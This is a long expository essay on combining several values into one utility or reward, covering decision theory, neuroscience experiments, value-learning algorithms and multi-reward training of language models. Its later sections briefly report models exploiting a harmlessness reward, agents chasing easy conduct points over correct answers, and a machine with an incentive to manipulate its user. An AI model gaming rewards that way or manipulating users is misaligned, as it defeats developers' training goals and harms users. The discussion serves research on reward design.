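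Suppose k₁ is 0.4 and k₂ is 0.3. Then k is 2.5, because 0.4 + 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 1. The first coin is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. This person prefers the first coin because it can give both good things together. If the weights added up to 1, k would be zero, both coins would be worth 0.5, and the utility would be a plain sum. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.6, as they might be for two things that can replace each other, k would be negative and the second coin would be worth 0.65, more than the first.

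Talmi and Pine misstate additive independence, which compares one whole lottery with another rather than the outcomes within each. Their first lottery is between a large sandwich for $4 and a small one for $2, and their second is between a large sandwich for $2 and a small one for $4. They say that under additive independence, someone indifferent between the two outcomes of the first lottery would also be indifferent between the two outcomes of the second. Nobody would be, so they conclude that sandwiches and money don't simply add. But suppose the large sandwich is worth $6 to someone and the small one $4. The first lottery leaves them $2 better off either way, and the second leaves them $4 or $0 better off, which is also $2 on average. They are indifferent between the lotteries, as additive independence requires, even though they prefer the large sandwich for $2 to the small one for $4.

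Park and colleagues mention people who prefer red wine with cheese but white wine with fish. The formula cannot reproduce that reversal with any weights between 0 and 1, because good weather never lowers U, whatever the beach is like.

### What certain outcomes can't reveal

Choices between certain holidays don't show whether this person adds. With the numbers above, the formula can be rearranged as

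1 + 2.5U = (1 + u₁) × (1 + 0.75u₂)

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a sum of one term for the weather and one for the beach. That sum ranks all certain holidays exactly as U does. An observer who had seen only such choices could fit a sum to them perfectly, then wrongly predict that the person would be indifferent between the two coins.

The same test could help with money and pain. One coin would give either 40p without a shock or a shock without money. The other would give both or neither. In the first experiment's example, one person feels money half as much when in pain. For them, 40p alone is worth 40, a shock alone −10 and the two together 20 − 10 = 10, so the first coin is worth 15 and the second 5. For the person who adds but chooses erratically under threat, a shock is worth −20 and both coins are worth 10. They should pick each coin about half the time, however erratic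 they are. Neither Talmi's nor Park's experiment allowed this comparison. Talmi's participants saw money without a shock and a shock without money in separate trials, but no single option gave a chance of one or the other. Every offer in Park's experiment combined money with a shock.

### Why sums often fit anyway

Sums still predict many judgements well. In *The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction*, Cross (2022) modelled how much people valued foods as a weighted combination of the foods' nutrients, and this simple model fit well.

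A good fit is weaker evidence for adding than it looks, as the holiday example shows. The weight on its product term is 0.3, as large as the weight on the beach. Yet the sum

0.55u₁ + 0.45u₂ − 0.075

never misses U by more than 0.075. If holidays were spread evenly over all combinations of weather and beach, it would account for 98.5% of the variation in U. Noise in people's answers could easily hide the rest. For predicting ratings of ordinary foods, the difference hardly matters. For choosing between the two coins it matters completely, since this sum values both at 0.425. Engineers who add up a system's scores for several aims rely on a similar approximation.

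Bundles of items fit a plain sum less well. Cross found that people combined the values of the items subadditively, so a bundle was worth less than the sum of its parts. If a sandwich is worth £4 and a salad £3, the pair might be worth £6. Both foods may satisfy the same hunger, which would make k negative. Or people may add the items' values but count each extra pound's worth a little less, which would lower the value of any large bundle, even one of unrelated items. Comparing bundles of similar and dissimilar items could help separate these explanations.

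Cross also extended the idea of weighted attributes to people playing Atari video games, using features that an artificial neural network had learned from the screen. Those features are complicated nonlinear functions of the image, and a feature can itself be a product, so a model that combines weighted features provides little evidence about whether people add values.

### Quality times quantity

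Some pairs of attributes should be multiplied. In *Computing Value from Quality and Quantity in Human Decision-Making*, de Berker, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2019) studied gift cards for 13 shops. The quantity was the amount on the card, up to £20, and the quality was how much a person liked being able to spend money at that shop. A card with no money on it is worth nothing, however good the shop, so these two attributes are more like a prize and the chance of winning it than like money and pain.

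Forty-seven people bid for each shop's card at 12 amounts. The researchers drew a straight line through each person's bids for each shop and took its slope as the shop's quality. A slope of 0.9 means another pound on the card raises the bid by 90p. A £10 card with that slope is worth about £9, more than a £15 card with a slope of 0.5.

This definition partly assumes that values multiply, since a slope is a value per pound. It could still have revealed adding, because someone who added a fixed bonus for a favourite shop would have had parallel lines, with the same slope for every shop. But the researchers chose people for the later brain scans partly because their slopes differed, so the scanned group can't show how common multiplying is.

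### What brain scans can settle

Brain activity might distinguish between two rules when choices can't. Talmi and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas involved in weighing costs and benefits, tracked money less closely when people expected pain. That fits the interactive model. But to isolate the signal for money, the analysis attributed to pain any activity that money and pain could both explain, so it couldn't test the additive effect of pain.

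Park and colleagues used brain scans to break the tie between their models. The interactive models matched brain activity better in several regions, including part of the anterior cingulate, and the independent models matched it better in none. But the scans showed no significant difference anywhere between curved and straight values, even though curved values clearly fit the choices better. That makes the scans doubtful evidence on the subtler difference between interactive and independent models. The researchers also didn't correct these comparisons for the large number of places they examined.

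Other brain scans have also shown additive effects. In *Additive Effects of Monetary Loss and Positive Emotion in the Human Brain* (2024), the effects of losing money and seeing pleasant pictures added together in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. That study measured responses while people were experiencing the outcomes. Most of the earlier studies it reviews found interactions while people were anticipating outcomes, but one found additive effects during anticipation too. How the effects combine may differ between brain regions, tasks or kinds of cost.

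Another question is whether the brain converts all goods and costs to one scale. QPRN (2022), a Quebec network of pain researchers, describes an experiment that combined ten levels of pain with ten amounts of money. Mathieu Roy, the study's senior author, told Neuroscience News that activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose with the money and fell with the pain, "almost a common currency". Both the additive and the interactive model predict this pattern. Fransen (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*, reports that some prefrontal regions first represent how much each attribute matters for the person's current goal, and another then combines these into a single value.

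Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain routinely computes such a value. They accept that it can when necessary, but people can choose between an orange and a car without pricing either. Activity that rises with value could reflect attention or the vigour of a planned movement. People can also choose by simple rules, such as comparing options on one attribute and moving to the next only if the first doesn't decide it. If the brain stored one value for each thing, different ways of measuring that value should agree, but prices and ratings of the same gambles often don't. In Cross's results, the brain's signals for single items and for bundles adjusted to the range of values on offer, so the same level of activity could stand for different values in different settings.

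People can behave as if they had a utility function, so Hayden and Niv's objection still allows one as a description of choices. But using it beyond the choices it was inferred from is dangerous. Suppose a man in Park's experiment would refuse the strongest shock at any price and otherwise accepts every offer above 20 cents. An observer who assumes that he adds the values of money and pain has to assign that shock a finite cost. €1.20 would fit his choices, since no offer exceeded 99 cents. A machine using this estimate would accept the shock on his behalf for €2.

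## Building one preference order from many partial values

In the experiments with money and shocks, people knew how much of each they might get. Values such as honesty, comfort or staying slim don't come in measured amounts, and people seldom say how much of one they would give up for another. A machine acting for someone still has to compare outcomes that serve these values to different degrees.

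### What is inside a preference

Sotala criticizes utility theory for treating preferences as "atomic units with no internal structure". One of his examples is a test called Less Is More, in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand that this will get them only two. An observer who recorded only the choices would conclude that the children prefer two treats to five.

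People also need the reasons behind their preferences when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked out that the new rule would be acceptable.

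His own account of values comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect to follow from it. The brain groups similar situations under concepts, and each concept picks up a good or bad feeling from the rewards that came with those situations. In this account, human values are concepts with such feelings attached. A person who is assaulted on a street may later feel fear at the thought of walking there. The feeling also depends on the state of the body, as it did for the rats that came to want salt.

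A machine could map a person's sources of reward, then their concepts and feelings, and use the map to rank outcomes. But Sotala gives no formula for combining the feelings when an outcome involves ten concepts that each evoke different ones. He expects the machine to predict how the person would settle conflicts between values, perhaps by considering each side in turn until one feels right. The answer may depend on which dilemma comes first, because intuitions overruled in one dilemma may be weaker in the next. He also admits that the account isn't specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

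### Armstrong's construction

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, has proposed an explicit way to combine values. It starts from partial preferences, each of which ranks some outcomes and leaves the rest unranked. The machine then takes four steps:

1. It translates each partial preference into a utility function.
2. It normalises the utilities, which means rescaling them so that they are comparable.
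3. It multiplies each utility by a weight for how strongly the person feels, and adds the results.
4. It adjusts the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences.

An earlier version, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, describes the weights in more detail. In it, each value has a weight and can endorse or oppose particular rewards. If someone holds "I like eating bacon" with a weight of 0.6 and "I want to keep slim" with a weight of 0.8, the machine would maximise 0.6 × bacon + 0.8 × slimness.

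Suppose the same person also thinks "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 0.5. This opposes the reward for slimness and cuts that reward's weight from 0.8 to 0.3. If the new value had a weight of 0.9, subtraction would give −0.1, and the machine would try to make the person fat. Someone who doesn't worry about their weight doesn't want that, so Armstrong stops the subtraction at zero.

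Values can also endorse or oppose other values. Suppose "short-term values are less important" has a weight of 0.5 and opposes the liking for bacon with a strength of 0.4. It should cut the weight of that liking by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. Because values may endorse one another in a circle, Armstrong puts them in every possible order, lets each one adjust only those that come after it, and averages the results. With two values, the cut applies in only one of the two orders, so the liking for bacon ends up with a weight of 0.5. The averaging halves the cut even though these two values don't form a circle.

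People have no settled view on many questions. Someone who has never thought about liposuction may oppose it after hearing that "lazy people can cheat" this way, and accept it after hearing that "efficient people can optimise". Armstrong would have the machine estimate the average weight the person would give liposuction across futures in which they form a view without undue influence. He says defining those futures is a critical problem he hasn't solved.

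The procedure can't accommodate some values. A weighted mixture can't satisfy someone who wants their ethics to follow total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and who regards even a 99.99% share for it as a failure. Other people would reject any answer a machine gave them about what they want. Armstrong aims for a result that is adequate rather than elegant. It must not be disastrous by the person's present values, and a strong value must have a strong influence unless the person's other values strongly oppose it.

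### A hundred people who may smile

Armstrong illustrates the normalising step with a population of 100 people and 101 possible worlds, which differ only in n, the number of people smiling. One partial preference is for more smiles. The other is a feeling that it becomes creepy when almost everyone smiles all the time. He translates them into

U₁ = 2n − 100

U₂ = 0 when n is 94 or less, and 2 × (94 − n) above that

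The feeling about creepiness doesn't rank a world with 20 smiles against one with 30. The translation scores both worlds 0, which treats the lack of a ranking as a tie.

Armstrong then divides each utility by the difference between its best and average scores. U₁ has a best score of 100 and an average of 0, so he divides it by 100. U₂ has a best score of 0 and an average of −42/101, so he divides it by about 0.42. Each extra smile now adds 0.02 under the first preference, and each smile beyond the 94th subtracts 4.81 under the second. With equal weights, the best world has 94 smiles. 100 smiles would be best only if the second preference had less than 1/240 of the first one's weight.

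He also reverses both preferences, so that smiles are bad in general but a world in which almost everyone smiles has a special appeal. The second utility's best score is now 12 and its average is still 0.42, so he divides it by the difference, 11.58. Going from no smiles to 100 loses 2 points on the first preference and gains only 1.04 on the second. With equal weights, the best world has no smiles.

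Other ways of normalising are just as easy to calculate, and some give different answers with the same equal weights.

| Divide each utility by | Best number of smiles, original pair | Best number of smiles, reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus average (Armstrong's choice) | 94 | 0 |
| Best minus worst | 94 | 0 or 100 (a tie) |
| Standard deviation | 94 | 100 |
| Nothing | Any number from 94 to 100 (a tie) | 0 |

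The reversed pair can therefore lead to a world where nobody smiles or one where everybody does, depending on a choice that Armstrong calls somewhat arbitrary. His argument for his method concerns two preferences over the 101 worlds. One ranks a single world best, the other ranks a single world worst, and each ties the rest. After normalising, the gap between the single world and the rest is 1.01 for the first preference and 101 for the second, so the dislike usually wins. Armstrong thinks this is acceptable because avoiding one world leaves 100 to choose from, whereas insisting on one leaves no choice.

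Any method that uses an average or a worst case also depends on which worlds the machine includes. Suppose someone who values quiet and company equally is choosing between a library (1 for quiet, 0 for company) and a café (0 for quiet, 1 for company). The two tie. Now the machine adds a nightclub that scores −8 for quiet and 0 for company, because nobody can hear anyone talk. With Armstrong's method, the library's lead in quiet becomes 0.3 and the café's lead in company becomes 1.5, so the machine picks the café. This person would never go to the nightclub, but including it changes the choice between the other two, as including the sold-out kettle might.

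Armstrong regards the sum as a fallback. He would rather ask why the person holds each preference. If they like smiles as a sign of happiness, and find universal smiling creepy because something unnatural might be causing it, then a hundred happy people smiling needn't be creepy. This is close to Sotala's complaint about the landowners, since the ranking alone leaves out the reason that would resolve the conflict.

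### Exchange rates that change with the situation

Adding preferences with fixed weights implies a fixed exchange rate between them. If two normalised preferences have weights of 2 and 1, the person will always give up two units of the second for one of the first, however much of each they already have. Armstrong began with a weighted sum, then considered a smooth minimum, in which the least satisfied preference counts most. He later proposed that the machine should copy how people actually trade off their preferences, with exchange rates that depend on the situation and on how well each preference is already satisfied.

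The machine would have to predict these rates for situations unlike any the person has been in. The person's preferences about their own preferences could limit the rates in those situations. For instance, someone who holds a universal moral principle would want it to apply in extreme cases too.

A changing exchange rate can still come from a sum. The usual smooth minimum of two satisfaction levels, x and y, ranks outcomes in the same order as

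−e^(−x) − e^(−y)

which adds one term for each preference. Levels of 2 and 2 score −0.27 and levels of 0 and 4 score −1.02, so the balanced outcome wins, although a plain sum would give 4 for both. A product also has a changing exchange rate, and its logarithm is a sum.

No choice of scale can make the rule a sum if the rate at which a person trades one preference for another depends on a third. A driver might give up a lot of comfort for speed when the car is quiet, but very little when it is noisy. If speed, comfort and noise each contributed a separate term, noise could not affect the trade between the other two.

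The observed rates may not fit any utility function. Suppose that, in one situation, a driver would give up two small units of comfort for one of speed, and two of quiet for one of comfort. The driver should then be willing to give up four units of quiet for one of speed. If the driver would give up only three, the rates are inconsistent. Armstrong expects the machine to smooth out much of this noise, but it would first have to classify the inconsistency as noise.

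### Learning the values and their weights

Armstrong's construction doesn't specify where the utilities and weights come from. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both from data. Somebody first names the relevant values, such as efficiency and sustainability. One algorithm then learns what each value means in a particular setting (its "grounding"), and another learns how much weight each person gives it.

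They assume that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, and that people differ only in the weights. They also assume that a person's overall score for an outcome is a weighted sum with no negative weights. In their example, a driver compares two routes:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Score with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

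The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but takes the less efficient route because it is so much more sustainable. The researchers also point out that the weights depend on the units. If the machine counted fuel in units twice as large, the same driver's weights would be equal.

To learn what a value means, the first algorithm uses comparisons between pairs of routes or other sequences of actions. An expert states how much better A serves the value than B, as a number between 0 and 1:

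y = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the softmax formula, but y measures the strength of a judgement instead of the probability of a choice. An answer of 0.88 means A's score is about 2 higher. The algorithm adjusts a neural network until its scores reproduce the experts' answers. If the answers are exact and a chain of comparisons links all the routes, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any ranking.

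Few people could give such exact answers. The researchers suggest asking for ratings instead and putting those into the formula. Ratings of 4 and 2 would also give 0.88. This assumes that each step on the rating scale is the same size, and that a step means as much for comfort as for efficiency.

The second algorithm infers weights from a person's actions. It starts with an initial set of weights and calculates how often a softmax planner with those weights would take each action in each situation. It then compares these frequencies with the person's and raises the weights of values that the person served more than the planner did. It repeats this until the frequencies match.

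Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in two settings. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving lives no matter what). In the other, drivers on 714 road segments from Shanghai care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The researchers generated 10,000 comparisons for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers.

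The first algorithm learned the values well. For several sets of weights, the learned scores ranked at least 98.7% of test pairs correctly for the firefighters, and all of them for the drivers. The second algorithm recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002, but its estimates of some of the drivers' weights were far from the true values.

| Simulated person | True weights | Learned weights | Test pairs ranked correctly |
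|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Driver 1 (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Driver 2 (same values) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

Driver 2 doesn't care about sustainability, but the algorithm gave sustainability a weight of 0.148. On these roads, fast routes also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save fuel often take the same routes. The learned weights reproduced driver 2's routes almost perfectly. But suppose a new road saved one unit of time and used four more units of fuel, with no difference in comfort. Driver 2 would gain 0.67 by taking it. The learned weights give 0.447 − 4 × 0.148 = −0.145, so a machine using them would avoid the road.

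These tests were also easier than the real problem. The simulated people added their values, as the algorithm assumes, and the algorithm learned the weights from each person's complete plan of action instead of a limited number of demonstrations. The results show that the method can work when its assumptions are true, but not that real people's values combine this way.

In a second study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into groups that share a set of weights. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their comparisons, updates the weights and the meanings of the values, and repeats. This avoids both fitting one average to everybody and making a separate estimate for each person.

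The researchers simulated 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights, and 28 cars with 14 sets that balanced reaching a destination against safety and comfort. The algorithm usually found four groups of firefighters, and between four and six groups of cars. The groups' weights predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' comparisons and 90.8% of the cars', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an earlier method. The algorithm was less accurate at learning what comfort meant to the cars, and the meaning it learned agreed with only 75% of their comparisons.

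### When one value counts only if another is met

A hypothetical driver cares about comfort only on trips that arrive on time. On half of the trips, the driver has two punctual routes and always takes the comfortable one. On the other half, traffic makes both routes late, and the driver picks at random. The driver therefore takes the comfortable route 75% of the time.

The second algorithm would look for a weight that makes a softmax planner take the comfortable route as often as the driver does. If the routes differ by one unit of comfort, that weight is ln 3, or about 1.1. The planner then picks the comfortable route on 75% of both punctual and late trips, whereas the driver picks it on 100% of punctual trips and 50% of late ones. If emptier roads let the driver be punctual on 90% of trips, the comfortable route's share rises to 95%. The inferred weight then nearly triples to 2.9, although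 the driver's values haven't changed.

A designer who suspected this could add "comfort on punctual trips" as a separate value. But the algorithm adds up rewards for each stretch of road, and nobody knows whether a trip is punctual until it ends, so the description of each stretch would have to include the time elapsed and the deadline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about keeping promises, which a step-by-step reward can't easily represent unless each state includes the relevant history.

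Both papers on learned value systems leave non-linear rules and context-dependent weights to future work. The first suggests that a driver might generally prioritise efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. It favours separate sets of weights for different contexts over a neural network that combines the values, because people could still read the weights.

Weights that depend on context could describe the punctual driver by giving comfort a weight of 1 on trips that arrive on time and 0 on late ones. But they could also make a machine arrive late on purpose to stop discomfort from counting. Suppose a punctual trip over rough roads scores −1 for time and −3 for comfort, and a late trip scores −3 for time. The totals are −4 and −3, so the machine would choose the late trip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a machine that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive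 to move into the contexts with higher scores, perhaps by manipulating its user. They propose ranking outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts and leaving the rest unranked.

### Whether values reduce to one number

This proposal is part of their larger objection to utility functions. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but people may have no ranking for some pairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding £100 to either option should make the person prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. They also cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

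They suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately for each value, then weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and finally chooses using a ranking that may have gaps. Even the first stage can be complicated, because judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do. In the Shanghai simulation, by contrast, efficiency was just travel time.

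This approach needs no normalisation when applied to the smiling worlds. A machine could rank one world above another only if it is at least as good on both utilities and better on one. The world with 94 smiles then ranks above every world with fewer, because it is better on the first utility and equal on the second. The worlds with 94 to 100 smiles remain unranked against each other, since each extra smile improves one score and worsens the other. The machine can rule out 94 of the 101 worlds and leave the choice among the other seven to the person.

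Defenders of utility functions reply that someone with gaps in their preferences can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose the person in the democracy prefers neither country to the other, so they are willing to swap the democracy for the secure country. For the same reason, they are then willing to swap the secure country for a democracy with a slightly higher risk of poverty than the first. This leaves them worse off than when they started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive version of this argument.

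Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen answer that the person can refuse any option that is worse than one they previously turned down. Someone who gave up the original democracy should therefore refuse the poorer one. This prevents the loss, but it makes preferences harder to infer from choices. Two people in the secure country may have the same preferences, but only the one who gave up the original democracy has to refuse the poorer one. An observer who saw only their latest choices might conclude that they wanted different things.

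A more practical reply is that when there are many values, a machine that ranks outcomes only if all the values agree will seldom rank any. With 20 independent values and no ties, the chance that one of two options is better on all 20 is about 1 in 524,000. Real values overlap, so agreement should be more common, but a household robot would still have to ask its owner about almost everything. To be useful, it would need some exchange rates between values. Armstrong's standard of adequacy seems reasonable, because a rough sum that respects every strong value may be better than no decision.

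This reply works best for small choices that can't wait. A decision about emigrating can wait until the person makes up their mind, but a machine with a complete ranking of countries might push them towards the one with the higher score rather than wait. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept utility functions for particular tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, but object to using one for a person's whole life. A route planner can ask a driver to set weights for time, fuel and comfort, but it should check that the driver wants comfort on late trips.

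## Combining reward scores when training AI systems

Developers who train a language model to be good in several ways also have to combine several values into one number. They usually get each value from a reward model, which is typically another language model that scores answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the answers people prefer tend to score higher. The softmax rule links the scores to people's comparisons, so only the gaps between scores matter. Developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly.

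One score is often not enough, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) recount in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The language model learned to exploit the harmlessness part, so Bai and colleagues had to change the proportions of the data. With a separate reward model for each property, developers can instead choose how to combine the scores.

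### Three rules for one pair of answers

Suppose a user asks about a medicine. One answer is thorough but risky, and scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. Another is cautious and scores 1 for each. A score of 0 means the answer is as good as a barely acceptable reference answer, so the logistic function turns each score into the probability that a rater would find the answer better than the reference.

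| Rule | Thorough answer (4, −2) | Cautious answer (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2 | 2 |
| Product of the probabilities | 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.12 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 |
| Minimum of the scores | −2 | 1 |

The sum can't separate the two answers, and giving helpfulness slightly more weight than harmlessness makes the risky one win. The product and the minimum both favour the cautious answer. They can disagree with each other, though. An answer that scores 5 and 0.9 has a lower minimum than the cautious answer but a higher product, 0.71, because the product gives some credit for the extra helpfulness. (Multiplying the scores themselves would be a mistake, since an answer with −4 and −2 would get 8.)

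### Summing log-probabilities

Wang and colleagues want the trained model to write the answers that the original model would have written, but only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the original probability of each answer by the probability that the answer is good.

Standard training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the ideal result is

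new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^reward

The two match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. For one property, the researchers therefore replace the raw score r with

log σ(r − reference score)

where σ is the logistic function. For several properties, they add these logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The thorough answer gets −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15 and the cautious one gets −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63. Training should then make the cautious answer about 4.6 times as likely, relative to the thorough one, as it was in the original model.

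Adding the raw scores is equivalent to multiplying the odds that an answer beats the reference on each property. In an example from the paper, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties. Another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The odds multiply to 9 × 9 = 81 for the first answer and 0.82 × 99 = 81 for the second, so their summed raw scores tie. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. Odds can grow without limit, so a huge success on one property can make up for a failure on another, which can't happen with probabilities because they can't exceed 1.

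The limit also matters when there is only one property. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer about 10 times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't tell two such answers apart reliably, so a large change in likelihood would mostly amplify its errors.

The rule assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, raters' judgements of one property are independent of their judgements of the others. It still allows helpful answers to be more harmful in general. Suppose half the raters think the question about medicine comes from a nurse and judge an answer both helpful and harmless, while the other half think it comes from a teenager and judge it neither. The answer is judged to be both half the time, but the product gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An answer with independent 60% chances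 of being judged helpful and harmless would score higher, at 0.36, although it is judged to be both less often. Separate reward models can't be used to detect this error, because neither measures how often raters judge an answer to be both.

Choosing the reference answers is also a value judgment. If the developers lower the harmlessness reference by 6 points, the harmlessness scores in the example become 4 and 7. The thorough answer then gets 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 and the cautious one gets 0.73 × 0.999 = 0.73, so the thorough answer now scores higher. Wang and colleagues accept that the references serve the same purpose as weights in a sum.

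The researchers tested the rule with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and two reward models trained on published comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They compared it with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best result. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum did better than the weighted sum however far training moved the model from its starting point.

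Adding the transformed scores also worked better than adding the raw scores when the researchers left the model unchanged and picked the best of up to 191 answers, a method that leaves less room for exploiting errors in the scores. They attribute that improvement mainly to the requirement that both properties be good. With more training, the raw sum fell much further behind as the model found shortcuts. In tests with a single score, models trained on raw scores often wrote lists or told users to consult a professional, and the transformation made both less common.

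The measure of success favours the method because both require an answer to be good on each property. A developer who would accept a slightly more harmful answer for a large gain in helpfulness might prefer the weighted sum.

### A softer minimum

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a compromise between a sum and a minimum. (Smith also proposed the two-attribute model of salt hunger with Read.) A maximin rule chooses the option whose worst score is highest. Their soft version gives bad scores extra weight without ignoring good ones. It transforms each score x and then adds the results:

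f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The thorough answer gets 1.61 − 6.39 = −4.78 and the cautious one gets 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. A score of zero stays zero, so an agent can still compare an action with doing nothing.

Under this rule, unlike a plain sum, shrinking every score by the same factor can change which answer wins. An answer that scores 4 and −1 has a combined score of −0.11 and loses to the cautious answer. If all the scores are a tenth as large, its combined score is 0.23 and it beats the cautious answer's 0.19, because the curve is almost straight near zero.

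The researchers tested the rule in four small grid worlds, each with a main task and an "alignment" objective, which penalized side effects:

- In two of the worlds, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop some on the way. It can pick them up again in one world, but they break in the other.
- In the third, an agent can go through doors quickly and leave them open, close them behind it, or take a longer route.
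- In Sokoban, named after a puzzle game, an agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner from which it can't return.

Researchers compared the soft maximin rule with an earlier rule that first brings the alignment objective up to a set threshold and then maximizes performance on the main task. After 5,000 rounds of learning, the best new rule and the threshold rule performed about equally well. Their scores during learning, averaged over 100 repetitions, differed more.

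| World | Soft maximin | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

The soft maximin rule clearly won with breakable bottles but failed in Sokoban, seemingly because of scale. When the researchers multiplied the alignment values by 10, its Sokoban score rose to 10.92, slightly above the threshold rule's 10.72. Somebody has to choose a suitable scale for the soft rule, as they do a threshold for the threshold rule.

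In the first experiment, the agent transformed its estimate of the total future reward for each objective. In a second experiment, it transformed each reward as it arrived. Three penalties of −1 come to −5.2 if the agent transforms them one at a time, but to −19.1 if it adds them up first. With this change, the soft rule lost its advantage with breakable bottles and did much worse than the threshold rule in the world with doors.

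Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask a person when a plain sum favours an action that the soft rule rejects and there is no other usable plan.

### What developers use now

Weighted sums are still common. *DeRaDiff* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines the combination of several rewards as a weighted sum. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a sum that gave an agent 1 point for a correct answer and further points for good conduct, such as basing the answer on what its tools returned and avoiding redundant steps. This improved the agent's conduct more than rewarding correctness alone did. But the agent earned the conduct points even when its answer was wrong, and they were often easier to get than the point for correctness.

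In a hypothetical example, each correct answer earns 1 point, and points for conduct are added. An agent that concentrates on hard questions gets 30% of them right and earns 0.2 points for conduct, for an average of 0.5. An agent that concentrates on appearances gets 10% right and earns 0.6 for conduct, for an average of 0.7, so training favours the second agent. If the scores were multiplied so that conduct counted only when the answer was correct, the averages would be 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, and training would favour the first. However, when scores are multiplied, an agent that almost never succeeds earns almost nothing, so it has little to learn from.

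Changing the weights in a summed reward changes which results score higher, but training doesn't reliably find those results. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models to write formal process models and scored the results on several kinds of quality. Giving one kind more weight didn't improve that kind for Llama 3.1. Training instead pushed the model into a narrow style that mostly broke the notation's rules. The larger Qwen2.5 responded to the weights, but not always in the intended direction.

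Other researchers change the scores before adding them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) reviews the usual options. Replacing scores with ranks makes them comparable but discards the size of the differences. Rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1 keeps the sizes, but one extreme candidate can leave all the others with nearly equal scores. The nightclub caused the same problem for Armstrong's normalisation. The 2026 paper proposes weights that adapt to the candidates.

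*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares ways of combining scores from a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer. With Qwen3.6-27B and one set of rubrics, binary scores gave an exactly correct ranking 17% of the time, compared with 37% for the original scores and 42% for the paper's own method. The results for pairs of answers were much closer, at 89%, 93% and 94%. The choice of method therefore matters more when a developer needs the full ranking than when they only need the better of two answers.

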